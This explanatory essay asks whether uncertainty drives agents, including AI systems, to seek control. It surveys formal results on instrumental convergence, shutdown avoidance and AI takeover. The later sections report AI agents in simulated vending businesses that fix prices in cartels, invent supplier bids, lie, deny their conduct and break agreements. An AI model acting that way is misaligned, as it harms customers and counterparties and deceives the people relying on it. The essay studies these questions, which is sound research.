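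A pinball player can therefore raise their score even when they can't improve their predictions. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) acknowledges that an AI could outplay humans at pinball by reacting faster or by avoiding the most chaotic parts of the table. Beyond pinball, humans make plans that work even though they can't predict chaotic systems, so chaos alone doesn't show that a more capable planner would do no better than they do. One would also have to show that a particular task can't be done well without predicting its chaotic part.

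### Small corrections

A player who could touch the ball between bounces could keep it among the disks much longer. Suppose a machine measures the ball's position to within 0.1 millimetres and returns the ball to its intended path after every bounce. The machine has to predict only one bounce ahead, and the error never grows much beyond 0.5 millimetres. Without corrections, the same initial error would grow to more than 6 centimetres after four bounces.

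Chaos even allows the corrections to be smaller. Because errors grow so fast, a push of 0.1 millimetres now can also move the ball 6 centimetres four bounces later. Physicists use this sensitivity in what they call the control of chaos. Many chaotic systems pass close to paths that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them. A controller waits until the system comes near such a path, then applies small pushes to keep it there.

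The controller still needs to measure the system often, act before the error grows and push in roughly the right direction. A faster controller can work with worse predictions, and one that acts late can make up for it by pushing harder. The weather is hard to control because it is so large and people can influence it only weakly. AI Impacts notes that cloud seeding gives people partial control, but they would have to adjust their actions daily as new uncertainties grow.

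Part of the appeal of owning a supplier may be that the owner can change its instructions every week instead of forecasting a year's needs for an annual contract. But a flexible contract can also allow weekly changes, and ownership doesn't help if the supplier needs a year to adapt its machines.

### When control destroys information

Control can remove a signal that the controller was using. artint.info's *The Value of Information and Control* shows this with a person who hears a report of a possible fire and must decide whether to check for smoke and whether to call for help. The alarm may have gone off because someone tampered with it. Knowing whether someone had tampered with it would improve the person's expected result from −22.6 to −20.9, and controlling the tampering would improve it slightly more, to −20.7.

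Now suppose the person can decide whether there is smoke, but can't see whether there is a fire. The expected result falls to −23.2, which is worse than with no control, because smoke is no longer a useful sign of fire once the person can make or prevent it regardless of the fire. According to artint.info, control can't do harm in this way if the controller still sees everything that used to determine the variable. If the person sees whether there is a fire before deciding about the smoke, the expected result improves to −2.0, entirely because of that information.

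The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related argument about whole economies in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much of what a planner would need to know, such as which machine is idle or which customer can wait, is spread among millions of people and changes constantly. Hayek thought prices summarize this knowledge well enough for people to act on it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, even if they never learn whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin. A planner who fixes the price of tin removes that signal and has to find out about the shortage some other way.

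*Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James Scott, describes how planners simplify things to control them. German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, which were easier to count, manage and cut. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones did much worse. The foresters had kept records of timber but not of the undergrowth, dead wood and insects that kept the soil fertile, and they removed these without knowing the trees needed them.

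Neither argument rules out control. Hayek's argument applies most strongly to a planner who replaces a whole market, while a firm that buys one supplier can usually still see what others pay. Scott chose his cases because the plans failed, so the cases can't show how often such plans fail. Both arguments are still reasons for a controller to count lost information among the disadvantages of control.

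The manufacturer can lose information in the same way. Suppose it buys the supplier, which makes the input for 10 a unit and could sell it to others for 10 or 30. If the manufacturer ignores the outside price and always uses the input itself, it earns 15 a unit. But when the outside price is 30, it is turning an input it could sell for 30 into a product worth 25. If it checks the price and sells the input whenever the price is 30, it earns 20 in those cases and 17 on average. After paying the supplier's owners 8 a unit, it is left with 9, the same as with a free forecast and no supplier. If it ignores the price, it is left with 7, the same as with no forecast and no supplier.

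## Would an AI with unknown goals prefer actions that leave less to chance?

An AI with unknown goals would probably prefer actions that leave less to chance, but the preference may be slight. In the most careful model of the question, such an AI is somewhat more likely to choose an action with predictable results. Better forecasting shrinks this bias. The model doesn't show that the AI would try to take control of its surroundings.

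This question is part of the debate about instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar means. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the thesis. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to calculate digits of pi would probably both do better if they kept running, kept their goals and had more computing power. Bostrom also held that intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, and feared that a superintelligent machine would treat people as a threat or as raw material.

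Heninger and Johnson, writing for AI Impacts, proposed predictability as a further example. They argue that any intelligent being that makes plans is biased towards reducing chaos, because planning is easier in a predictable world. They relate this to James Scott's observation that planned forests, cities and even revolutions tend to be simpler than unplanned ones.

Much engineering fits this claim. Rails, for example, remove the need to predict where a train will go. But Heninger and Johnson point out that engineers also use chaos on purpose, as in dice and the turbulence that mixes sugar into lemonade. They were also unsure how much the idea should change decisions about AI. They describe the benefit of a predictable world but not what it would take to create one. Not every planner benefits from predictability, since a manufacturer that forecasts well and can stop production freely earns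 more in a volatile market.

### Drawing goals at random

One way to test the claim is to draw an agent's goals at random many times and see which actions most often come out best. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), did this mathematically. The model starts with a list of possible worlds, each a description of how everything might turn out. The agent's desires give each world W a number D(W), which is higher the better that world satisfies them. If the agent takes action A, it expects world W with probability P_A(W). The expected utility of A is the average of the numbers, weighted by these probabilities:

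EU(A) = Σ P_A(W) · D(W)

A rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Since nobody knows the agent's desires, Gallow treats D(W), how much the agent likes world W, as a random draw for each world. The draws all have the same average, are as likely to fall a given distance above it as below it, and are independent of one another.

Under these assumptions, each of any two actions is equally likely to be the better one. An agent choosing between a predictable action and an unpredictable one would therefore show no bias toward either.

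The bias appears only with three or more actions, because an action then has to beat several others at once. Its chance of doing so depends on how much its expected utility varies across possible sets of desires. Similarly, a single die roll comes up six one time in six, but two rolls average six only one time in 36. The expected utility of an action that could lead to many worlds is an average of many values, so the action is seldom the agent's most or least preferred.

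Gallow measures this with what mathematicians call the magnitude of a probability distribution, the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities:

‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²)

The magnitude is 1 if the action is certain to lead to one world, and it falls as the probability spreads over more worlds. If each world's utility is drawn from the same bell curve with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the action's expected utility is σ times the magnitude. Gallow proved that, in this case, an action's chance of being the best rises with its magnitude if the other actions stay the same.

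### A small bias among three actions

Suppose an agent has three actions. The first leads to one world for certain, the second is equally likely to lead to either of two worlds, and the third is equally likely to lead to any of three. All six worlds are different. The last column of the table shows what happens if a forecast makes the agent 90% sure which world each uncertain action would lead to, with the remaining 10% split equally among that action's other possible worlds.

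| Action | Magnitude | Chance of being best | Chance of being best after the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One world for certain | 1 | 37.5% | 34.3% |
| Two equally likely worlds | 0.71 | 32.4% | 32.9% |
| Three equally likely worlds | 0.58 | 30.1% | 32.8% |

Without a bias, each action would have a 33.3% chance of being chosen. The bias is therefore small, and the agent will still choose one of the uncertain actions more than 60% of the time.

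The certain action also has a 37.5% chance of being the worst of the three. Agents in this model that choose it do so because they happen to like the world it leads to, not because they value predictability itself. Heninger and Johnson argued instead that every planner gains from a predictable world. Gallow's result therefore gives some support to their conclusion but not to their argument.

The bias can be larger than in this example. Suppose one action has a certain outcome and the others could lead to so many possible worlds that their expected utility hardly varies. The certain action is then best whenever the agent likes its world more than average, which happens almost half the time. With three actions, the other two each have about a 25% chance of being best, which Gallow proved is the lowest possible. With ten actions, the certain one still has a nearly 50% chance, and the others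 have between 5% and 6% each.

How far this applies to real agents depends partly on the model's assumption that how much an agent likes one world is independent of how much it likes any other, even if the two differ only in the position of a leaf. An agent that cared only about paperclips would value those two worlds equally. It could therefore be indifferent between a predictable action and a very unpredictable one if it expected the same number of paperclips from either. Only uncertainty about paperclips matters to such an agent, but the magnitude counts uncertainty about everything.

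Gallow also assumes that a description of a world includes what the agent did, so two actions can never lead to the same world. This allows for agents that care how a result comes about, or that would rather not know the future. Without this assumption, the bias towards leaving less to chance can be much stronger. If an agent cares only about how many paperclips it gets, and can have 10, 20 or 30 for certain, a lottery over those amounts can never be better than getting its favourite amount for certain. Gallow thinks that including the action in the description suits real decisions better. That seems right for people, but a machine trained only on results might be closer to the paperclip example.

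### How forecasts can replace control

The model uses the agent's own probabilities, so the agent can raise a magnitude in two ways. It can control what happens, for example by repairing an unreliable machine so that using it has only one likely result. Or it can forecast better, by finding out in advance whether the machine will work.

Control usually makes one or a few actions more predictable. A good forecast can make every action more predictable at once, which reduces the advantage of the action that was already certain. In the example, a forecast that makes the agent 90% sure cuts the certain action's lead over the least certain one from 7.4 percentage points to 1.5. With perfect forecasts, all three magnitudes are 1 and the bias disappears. An agent that predicts very well should therefore show less of this bias than one that predicts badly.

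A single piece of news can also make an agent less sure, as when a trusted machine starts making a strange noise, but new information can't lower the squared magnitude on average. The limit is more serious in chaotic surroundings, where even a much better instrument lets an agent predict only a few steps further ahead. An agent there could make its results more predictable only through control or by avoiding the chaotic part, so Heninger and Johnson's claim is most plausible in such surroundings.

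This doesn't mean the agent would be biased towards seeking forecasts. Before a forecast arrives, the agent doesn't know what it will learn or how it will respond. Gallow similarly argues that an agent that makes itself more intelligent may leave more to chance, because it can't predict what its improved self will choose.

### Would the bias lead an AI to remove people?

A reader of Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected online that an agent biased towards predictable results might get rid of other people, because they are a large source of uncertainty. The reader also thought that a bias towards keeping options open, another of Gallow's results, would imply biases towards survival and acquiring resources.

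Gallow replied that a world without people may be more predictable, but the attempt to create it is not, because people would resist in ways that are hard to predict. The argument concerns how predictable the whole of history is, given the action. Someone else objected that other agents aren't random and often behave predictably. The first reader agreed, but maintained that a world with fewer agents would still be easier to predict and control.

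An example with invented numbers shows when Gallow's reply works. Suppose four futures are equally likely if the agent leaves people alone, which gives that option a magnitude of 0.5. If the agent tries to remove people and succeeds, only one future is possible, but if it fails, ten are equally likely. With a 40% chance of success, the attempt has a magnitude of 0.44, so it leaves more to chance than doing nothing. With a 90% chance, its magnitude is 0.90, so it leaves less. The two options have equal magnitudes when the chance of success is about 47%. Gallow's reply therefore works well for an agent that could easily lose, but is much weaker for one that is confident of winning.

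Gallow's other reply was that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either. This is a good answer to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the "default outcome" of building a superintelligence. It is less reassuring to anyone deciding whether to build one, because even a small chance of human extinction is a reason for caution.

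### Keeping options open

Gallow found two other biases, towards keeping one's current desires and towards actions that allow more choices later.

Suppose an agent will later choose between *a* and *b*, but can first adopt new desires that would make it choose *a*. There are three possible worlds: the agent keeps its desires and chooses *a*, keeps them and chooses *b*, or changes them and chooses *a*. If each is equally likely to be the one it now prefers, the agent keeps its desires two times out of three. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) objects that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take a necessary means to any goal it still has. This is a fair objection to calling the change irrational, but it doesn't seem to affect Gallow's calculation, in which the agent compares the possible worlds by the desires it has when it decides.

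The bias towards later choices can be much stronger. In one of Gallow's games, an agent sees a different prize each day, and the game ends when it takes one. The agent waits on the first day unless that day's prize is its favourite, so it waits 80% of the time with five prizes and 99% of the time with a hundred.

But a bias towards having more choices later can favour risking death. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. Many more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play, other things being equal. The safe option leaves less to chance, so Gallow's biases favour different options here.

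Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, had already proved a set of theorems about keeping options open. Their agent moves between states of its environment and collects a reward in each. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Unlike power in Emerson's sense, it isn't power over anyone in particular. The power of a state s is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

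Here V\*(s) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect from s onwards, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before (γ is between 0 and 1). R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer influence. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction turns the total into a reward per step.

If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, an agent that has been shut down for good has a power of 1/2, the average reward of the one state it is stuck in. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random rewards. With ten such states to choose from, its power is 10/11.

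The formula also shows how chance can reduce power. Suppose the agent has a button for each of two states, but each button works only 75% of the time and otherwise takes the agent to the other state. Its power falls from 0.67 to 0.58. If the buttons work only half the time, its power is 0.5, the same as after shutdown. An agent with almost any goal would therefore gain from more reliable buttons. This supports a narrower version of Heninger and Johnson's claim, in which agents have reason to reduce the randomness between their actions and the results.

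Turner and colleagues then asked which actions are best for most goals. Suppose an agent can end up in one of three states, shutdown, A or B, with rewards of 3, 1 and 0 in some order. Shutdown is best in two of the six possible orders, and staying on is best in the other four. With a thousand other states, shutdown would be best in only about one order in a thousand. They proved that, for this reason, agents that maximize their long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown in many environments. In Pac-Man, for example, most ways of assigning rewards make it better not to be caught by a ghost immediately.

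Turner and colleagues also conjectured that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but did not prove it. The agent in their model always knows its current state and the probability of each result of its actions, so their theorems can't show whether an agent without that knowledge would do better to acquire it or to take control. They acknowledge that in most real tasks the agent can't observe the whole environment, and that irregular randomness can make the conditions of their main theorem hard to meet.

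### What counting goals can predict

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to inferring behaviour from such counts. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states in which the agent counts sheep and that it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same kind of count shows that most goals favour entering it. If agents did enter it, engineers would have an easy way to make them safe. But a sophisticated agent might stay out because it sees that all the states in Dreamland are much alike, in which case the number of states would be a poor guide to what agents do.

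The second possibility is more believable, and it is a problem for Gallow's model, which would treat a thousand ways of counting sheep as a thousand unrelated draws. Both results depend on the agent's surroundings and on how finely the theorist divides them up.

Thorstad also doubts that rearranging an agent's rewards shows much about the agents people are likely to build. We can imagine someone who would help an old lady across the street having the opposite values and preferring to rob her, but that doesn't mean this person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options doesn't make it more likely. Similarly, training makes some goals far more probable than others.

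This is a strong objection to treating random goals as a forecast. But the comparison with a decent person assumes that training instils decent values fairly reliably, and people worried about AI dispute that. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but think it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

### When a forecast is itself a kind of power

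Joseph Carlsmith, another writer on AI risk, argued that power is useful for achieving objectives almost by definition. Gallow objects that such definitions make the thesis true but uninteresting. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends without cost, it is trivially useful, as are birthday candles that cost nothing.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tried to find a definition of power that is less trivial and doesn't depend on knowing the agent's goals. In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. Each plan gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome. One position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. Tarsney proved that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If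 the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the more powerful position and would accept at least a small risk to get it.

These results rest on weaker assumptions about the random goals than Gallow's do. The goals must not favour any outcome in advance or rule out any pattern of preferences, and the agent must care about something. The agent's liking for one outcome need not be independent of its liking for another.

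In Tarsney's model, free information can increase an agent's power and never reduces it, because the agent can always ignore it. Suppose an agent has to bet on a coin toss. If it doesn't know the result, either bet gives it a 50% chance of winning. If it learns the result before betting, it can win for certain, lose for certain or choose any chance in between. Choosing how the coin lands would give it the same range, so if it cares only about the bet, forecasting and control give it equal power. If it also cares which side lands up, control gives it more power, because a forecast can't change the chance of heads. This fits the more general result that perfect control is worth at least as much as a perfect forecast when both are free.

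Few real choices are this simple, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proved that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. In an example with four outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 prefers the first position, where it expects 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 prefers the second, where it expects 1/2 rather than 1/3. The choice depends on how many outcomes the agent likes, which determines whether it gains more from ruling out the worst outcome or from making the best one more likely. Gallow's measure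 doesn't distinguish the two positions either, since both lead to lotteries with a magnitude of 0.58.

The ranking problem matters less when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would want such power, unless getting it would require giving up a great deal or the agent already expects to do well without it. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may have relatively little predictive value in a world with many strong parties, like the present one.

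Tarsney also leaves open whether an agent that seeks power would take it from others. If a group of friends would all accept whatever pizza toppings any one of them suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others. Power becomes at least partly a contest when the parties want different things and won't give way.

Tarsney's agent doesn't know how the chance events will turn out, but it knows what they are and how likely each one is. It never faces an event that nobody had thought of, the kind of uncertainty that forecasting helps with least.

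### Plans that survive surprises

Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, consider an agent that can't work out in advance everything that might happen. They argue that a capable agent has most reason to seek a kind of power they call robustness, a position from which it can still reach its goal after something unexpected. If two people take the bus to the airport and only one can afford a taxi if the bus breaks down, that person has more power, even if the bus runs on time. Similarly, chess players try to control the centre early because it helps them deal with moves they can't yet foresee.

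Levinstein and Rushing's account is the closest of these to how organization theorists think about firms, but it is also the least exact because they prove no theorems. They distinguish robustness from control over resources that matter to people, such as money, materials or other people's decisions. An agent might need such control to make its plans robust, but it often has other ways to do so. For example, the traveller with taxi money can cope with a bus breakdown without controlling the bus company.

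Levinstein and Rushing give the example of an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi and needs computer chips for a very long time. It could seize the chip factories, or it could help maintain an economy that makes chips, improves their designs and survives environmental damage. A manufacturer faces a similar choice between buying its supplier and relying on a market with many suppliers. An AI without a body might also want people around to trade with. But Levinstein and Rushing think a takeover could be among the AI's best options if it saw people as a threat to its survival or needed large amounts of a material that people also need.

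They conclude that nobody can say whether an AI would seek dangerous control without knowing the AI's goals and abilities. They estimate a 25% chance that an advanced AI would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence, though this is a personal judgement that doesn't follow from their argument. Their estimate shows that people can reject the claim that power-seeking is nearly certain and still consider the danger serious.

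### From useful to likely

An agent may not pursue power even if power would help it. Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help most people get what they want, yet few try to become billionaires because of the time involved and the risk of failure. Some people answer that the drawbacks of acquiring resources would be much smaller for a superintelligence. Gallow objects that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this answer assumes something about the agent's desires. The objection is only partly convincing, because if a more capable agent can get the same resources with less time and energy, it gives up less of almost anything else it might want.

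Thorstad also argues that even if many agents would pursue power, this supports fears of catastrophe only if they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about fairness and other people. Thorstad thinks neither the theorems nor the informal arguments show that AI agents would lack such restraints.

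How an agent searches for plans could also matter. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* argues that reality determines how well each plan would work, but the agent's choice also depends on how it generates and filters plans. One agent might reject a dangerous plan that is likely to succeed and keep looking until it finds a safe one that also works, while another in the same situation takes the dangerous plan.

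*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to the idea of an agent with one overriding goal. People have many values, and which one guides them changes with circumstances. Someone who is very hungry eats without restraint, and remembers wanting to lose weight only when less hungry. On this view, having many values keeps an intelligent being adaptable in an unpredictable world, so a superintelligence would have no reason to get rid of them.

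These models can still describe an agent with many values, because a single number for each world can reflect a compromise among them. But such an agent could act differently. An agent that wants only paperclips can always use more metal, whereas one that also values company, variety and other people's freedom would lose something by taking control of everything. Which kind of agent developers get depends on how they train it. Gallow and Thorstad both conclude that judging the danger requires knowing more about the desires and abilities that real AI systems will have.

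## What have AI agents done in unpredictable surroundings?

AI agents running simulated businesses have fixed prices, bluffed suppliers and tried to make rivals depend on them. On real websites, agents have worked around restrictions that blocked their tasks. It is much less clear whether unpredictability drove any of this, because the agents also had more ordinary reasons, such as making money or finishing the job.

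To test whether AI agents respond to uncertainty by seeking control, researchers would have to vary how predictable an agent's surroundings are and let it spend resources on either a forecast or control. There may be no such experiment yet. The closest ones leave out the option of control, make reducing uncertainty the agent's goal, or keep predictability fixed.

### What the missing experiment could look like

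An experiment could be based on the manufacturer's numbers. An agent would sell a product for 25 a unit, with an input cost of either 10 or 30. In a more volatile version, the cost would be either 2 or 42. The lower cost would again have a 60% chance. Before each decision, the agent could buy a perfect forecast for 1 or pay to set the cost at its lower value. The researchers would set the price of control so that the forecast was always the slightly better purchase.

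| Expected profit per unit | Cost of 10 or 30 | Cost of 2 or 42 |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 7 | 7 |
| Forecast, at a price of 1 | 8 | 12.8 |
| Control, at a price of 7.5 or 10.7 | 7.5 | 12.3 |

Control is worth more in the volatile version, even to an agent that cares only about profit, so it has to cost more there. Such an agent would buy the forecast in both versions. If an agent chose control instead, and did so more often when costs were volatile, that would be good evidence of a preference for control that grows with uncertainty. Researchers could also offer a contract that fixes the cost at 18. The contract wouldn't raise average profit, so an agent that can't go bankrupt but still pays for it presumably values steadiness for its own sake.

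Researchers would then need to repeat the experiment in different words. An agent trained on thousands of business books may buy its supplier because companies in those books do so. Presenting the same choices as an abstract game would give it less to copy. Comparing a model before and after developers train it with rewards would help show whether the rewards produced the preference.

*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) comes close to studying forecasting in language-model agents, which are programs that run on the kind of model behind chatbots and can use software tools. At each turn, the agent acts on what it knows, gathers more evidence, asks the user a question or hands the matter to a person. To learn which choice was best, the researchers copied the environment at each decision point, tried each permitted option in its own copy for one turn, and let the same agent continue from there. This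 compares the options under identical circumstances, which studies of firms can almost never do. But none of the four options makes the surroundings more predictable, so the study can't show whether the agent would have preferred to do that.

The agent in *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) does manipulate its surroundings, a system whose rules it doesn't know. It chooses the starting conditions and inputs, observes the results and revises its beliefs. It is scored on how well it predicts unseen cases after a limited number of experiments. Like Arrow's firm, which bought a supplier to learn about prices, it intervenes so that it can forecast better. It gets no credit for keeping the system steady, so it has no reason to go on controlling it after learning how it works.

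### Agents rewarded for avoiding surprise

Some researchers have made predictability the goal itself. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2021), in *SMiRL*, trained agents that kept a running statistical summary of the situations they had met and earned more when the next situation looked familiar. The reward for reaching a state s is the logarithm of the probability that the summary gives it:

r(s) = log p(s)

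The agent receives a reward of about −0.7 for a state with an estimated probability of one half, and about −4.6 for a state with an estimated probability of one in a hundred. To get a high total reward, it therefore has to find familiar situations and stay in them.

In the video game Tetris, pieces keep falling, and an agent that does nothing soon faces a tall, messy pile it has never seen before. Clearing rows keeps the board nearly empty, so it looks much the same from one minute to the next. The agents learned to clear rows without receiving any points for it. In a shooting game, they learned to avoid fireballs.

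An agent rewarded for seeing predictable things could also succeed by staring at a wall in a quiet corner. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem with a method called IC2. The agent estimates the state of its whole environment, including parts it can't currently see, and gets a higher reward when that estimate is more certain and the environment changes less. In one test, the environment had an empty room and a room with moving dots, which the agent could stop permanently. Hiding in the empty room would have left the agent unsure where the dots were, so it learned to find them and stop them.

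The agent therefore had to both forecast and control, since it had to locate a dot before it could freeze it. This makes IC2 the closest match to a firm that studies its environment and tries to change it. But the reward adds both kinds of uncertainty reduction to the same total, with no separate penalty for either, so the experiment doesn't show which one an agent would choose if it could do only one.

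*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent method that lets an agent switch between seeking surprise and avoiding it. The agent learns which to do from feedback on how much it can change the level of surprise in its surroundings. This helps because an agent that only avoids surprise has little to learn when its surroundings are calm, and one that only seeks surprise may do badly in chaotic surroundings.

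All three projects show that agents can learn to make their surroundings predictable. The designers rewarded them for it, so the results don't show that agents would do so otherwise. The test environments also help the method look useful. In Tetris, keeping the board orderly helps an agent succeed, but an agent rewarded for avoiding surprise would explore poorly. Hugessen and colleagues needed a way to switch the goal off, which suggests that not all capable agents come to prefer predictability simply by learning to do well.

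### Running a vending machine for a year

The most detailed evidence about agents that nobody rewarded for predictability comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the company's main test, in which an agent manages stock, prices and supplier negotiations for a vending machine over a simulated year. The agent faces disruptions, and some suppliers try to cheat it. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, the agent starts with $500, sends and receives 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and is scored only on its final bank balance.

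In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and send money. Each agent deals with both suppliers it needs and rivals that can take its customers, which are the parties that matter in resource dependence theory.

Agents in these tests often tried to change what the other parties did. Futurism reported that one of Anthropic's Claude models formed a cartel in early 2026 and raised the price of bottled water to $3. It directed competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. When the competitors ran short of stock, it sold them chocolate bars at a large markup.

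Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives an example that fits Emerson's view of power as the other party's dependence. Claude Fable 5, a later model, planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In its notes, it wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". It also mentioned an opportunity to profit in those notes, but not a wish to know what the rival would do next.

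Claude Opus 5 used a similar tactic in July 2026. TechFeed reports that it started wholesaling without being told to and offered rivals a discount if they followed its retail prices. This would have made their prices more predictable, but also protected its margin.

The agents relied more on bluff with suppliers. Fable 5 lied that another distributor had quoted a lower price, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also invented supplier bids. Such a bluff may get a better price, but it doesn't reduce the agent's dependence as a real second supplier would, so it won't help if the first supplier fails to deliver.

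Good estimates often mattered a great deal in this setting. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, but ran its business worse. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also left its vending machine mostly empty, while Opus 4.7 kept its machine stocked. The fraud losses came from a failure of forecasting, because the agent misjudged suppliers, and the empty machine was partly a failure of buffering. A simple check on each wholesaler would have protected the agent from fraud without giving it any influence over suppliers.

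The tactics aimed at rivals didn't reliably make the agents more money, either. Fable 5 finished behind Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the Arena, although GPT-5.5 never accepted an offer to fix prices. In the July round, GPT-5.6 Sol ended with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, with about $3,200. TechFeed lists $11,182 as Opus 5's average over five solo runs. Some news reports give that figure as its Arena balance, but TechFeed is probably right because it lists the Arena balances separately.

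### Instructions, imitation and reward

The instructions explain part of this behaviour. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's published safety testing, quotes the instructions for an Arena test of another model, Claude Mythos Preview. They told each agent that it was competing with the others at the same location and threatened the less profitable ones with shutdown. That threat gives an agent a reason to weaken its rivals even if it can predict them perfectly. But the goal of making money doesn't specify the means, and GPT-5.5 pursued it without joining a cartel.

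The agents may also have been imitating businesses. Language models learn from text that includes plenty of writing about suppliers, monopolies and price wars. Fable 5 considered presenting a price-fixing deal as "market stabilization", and Opus 4.8 defended an overpriced Coke as "premium positioning". A model could have learned these phrases from business writing, and it may have learned the tactics there too. If so, the agents' behaviour partly reflects what people have written about firms, and isn't independent evidence that uncertainty makes any intelligent agent seek control.

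Andon Labs favours the explanation that models learn to misbehave when their training rewards it, and then find ways to justify what they do. Differences between models from the same developer fit this explanation better than one based on imitation. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. The two models probably learned from much of the same writing about business, so the difference may well come from later training. However, if both were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten.

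Fable 5 also sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to propose a deal. But the share of its emails about coordination was also more than twice as high, so it must have sent over twelve times as many coordination emails.

Fable 5 often mentioned that its customers weren't real, and used this as a reason not to pay them money it owed. It might behave better with real customers, though it had also called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" before proposing it. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to, so it didn't use the simulation to excuse every kind of misconduct.

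None of these explanations depends on uncertainty. All the agents faced difficult suppliers and changing prices, and the published comparisons were between different models, not different levels of supplier reliability. Andon Labs could test the role of uncertainty by running the same model with suppliers that always deliver and then with suppliers that fail at random, keeping average costs the same. If the model tried harder to control the unreliable suppliers, unpredictability would be a much better explanation.

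### Do agents fix prices to make rivals predictable?

Firms coordinate prices partly to make their rivals predictable, so price coordination among AI agents could also be a response to uncertainty. In the five Arena runs with Fable 5 that Andon Labs reported, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices, and Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals.

The agents did not reliably keep their agreements. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. In the same round, according to TechFeed, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke 2 and Kimi K3 broke 1. An agent that mainly wanted a predictable market would have reason to keep its word, because each broken agreement makes other agents less likely to cooperate. Breaking agreements fits the pursuit of profit better. It also fits the wish for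 autonomy that some theorists attribute to managers, since an agent that binds its rivals but not itself gains influence without limiting its own choices.

Agents can reach high prices without communicating with each other. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 sellers set prices repeatedly for 300 periods. Each seller saw past prices and its own profits, and could write notes to use in later periods. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation. The sellers still settled on prices above the competitive level, at the expense of customers.

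The wording of the instructions strongly affected prices. The seller charged more when told not to do anything that would undermine its profitability than when told that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales, though both instructions produced prices above the competitive level. This is a reason not to treat either result as the model's own preference, because a sentence that few users would question can change how strongly sellers compete.

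The sellers' written plans give some support to the idea that they were responding to uncertainty, but they don't show that uncertainty raised prices. Fish and colleagues found that fear of a price war contributed to the high prices. A seller with this fear is unsure how its rival will react to a price cut, and it avoids the problem by not cutting. This resembles what Cyert and March call a negotiated environment, except that the sellers didn't negotiate. But a price war is also unprofitable, and a seller certain that its rival would match every cut would have an even stronger reason to keep its price high.

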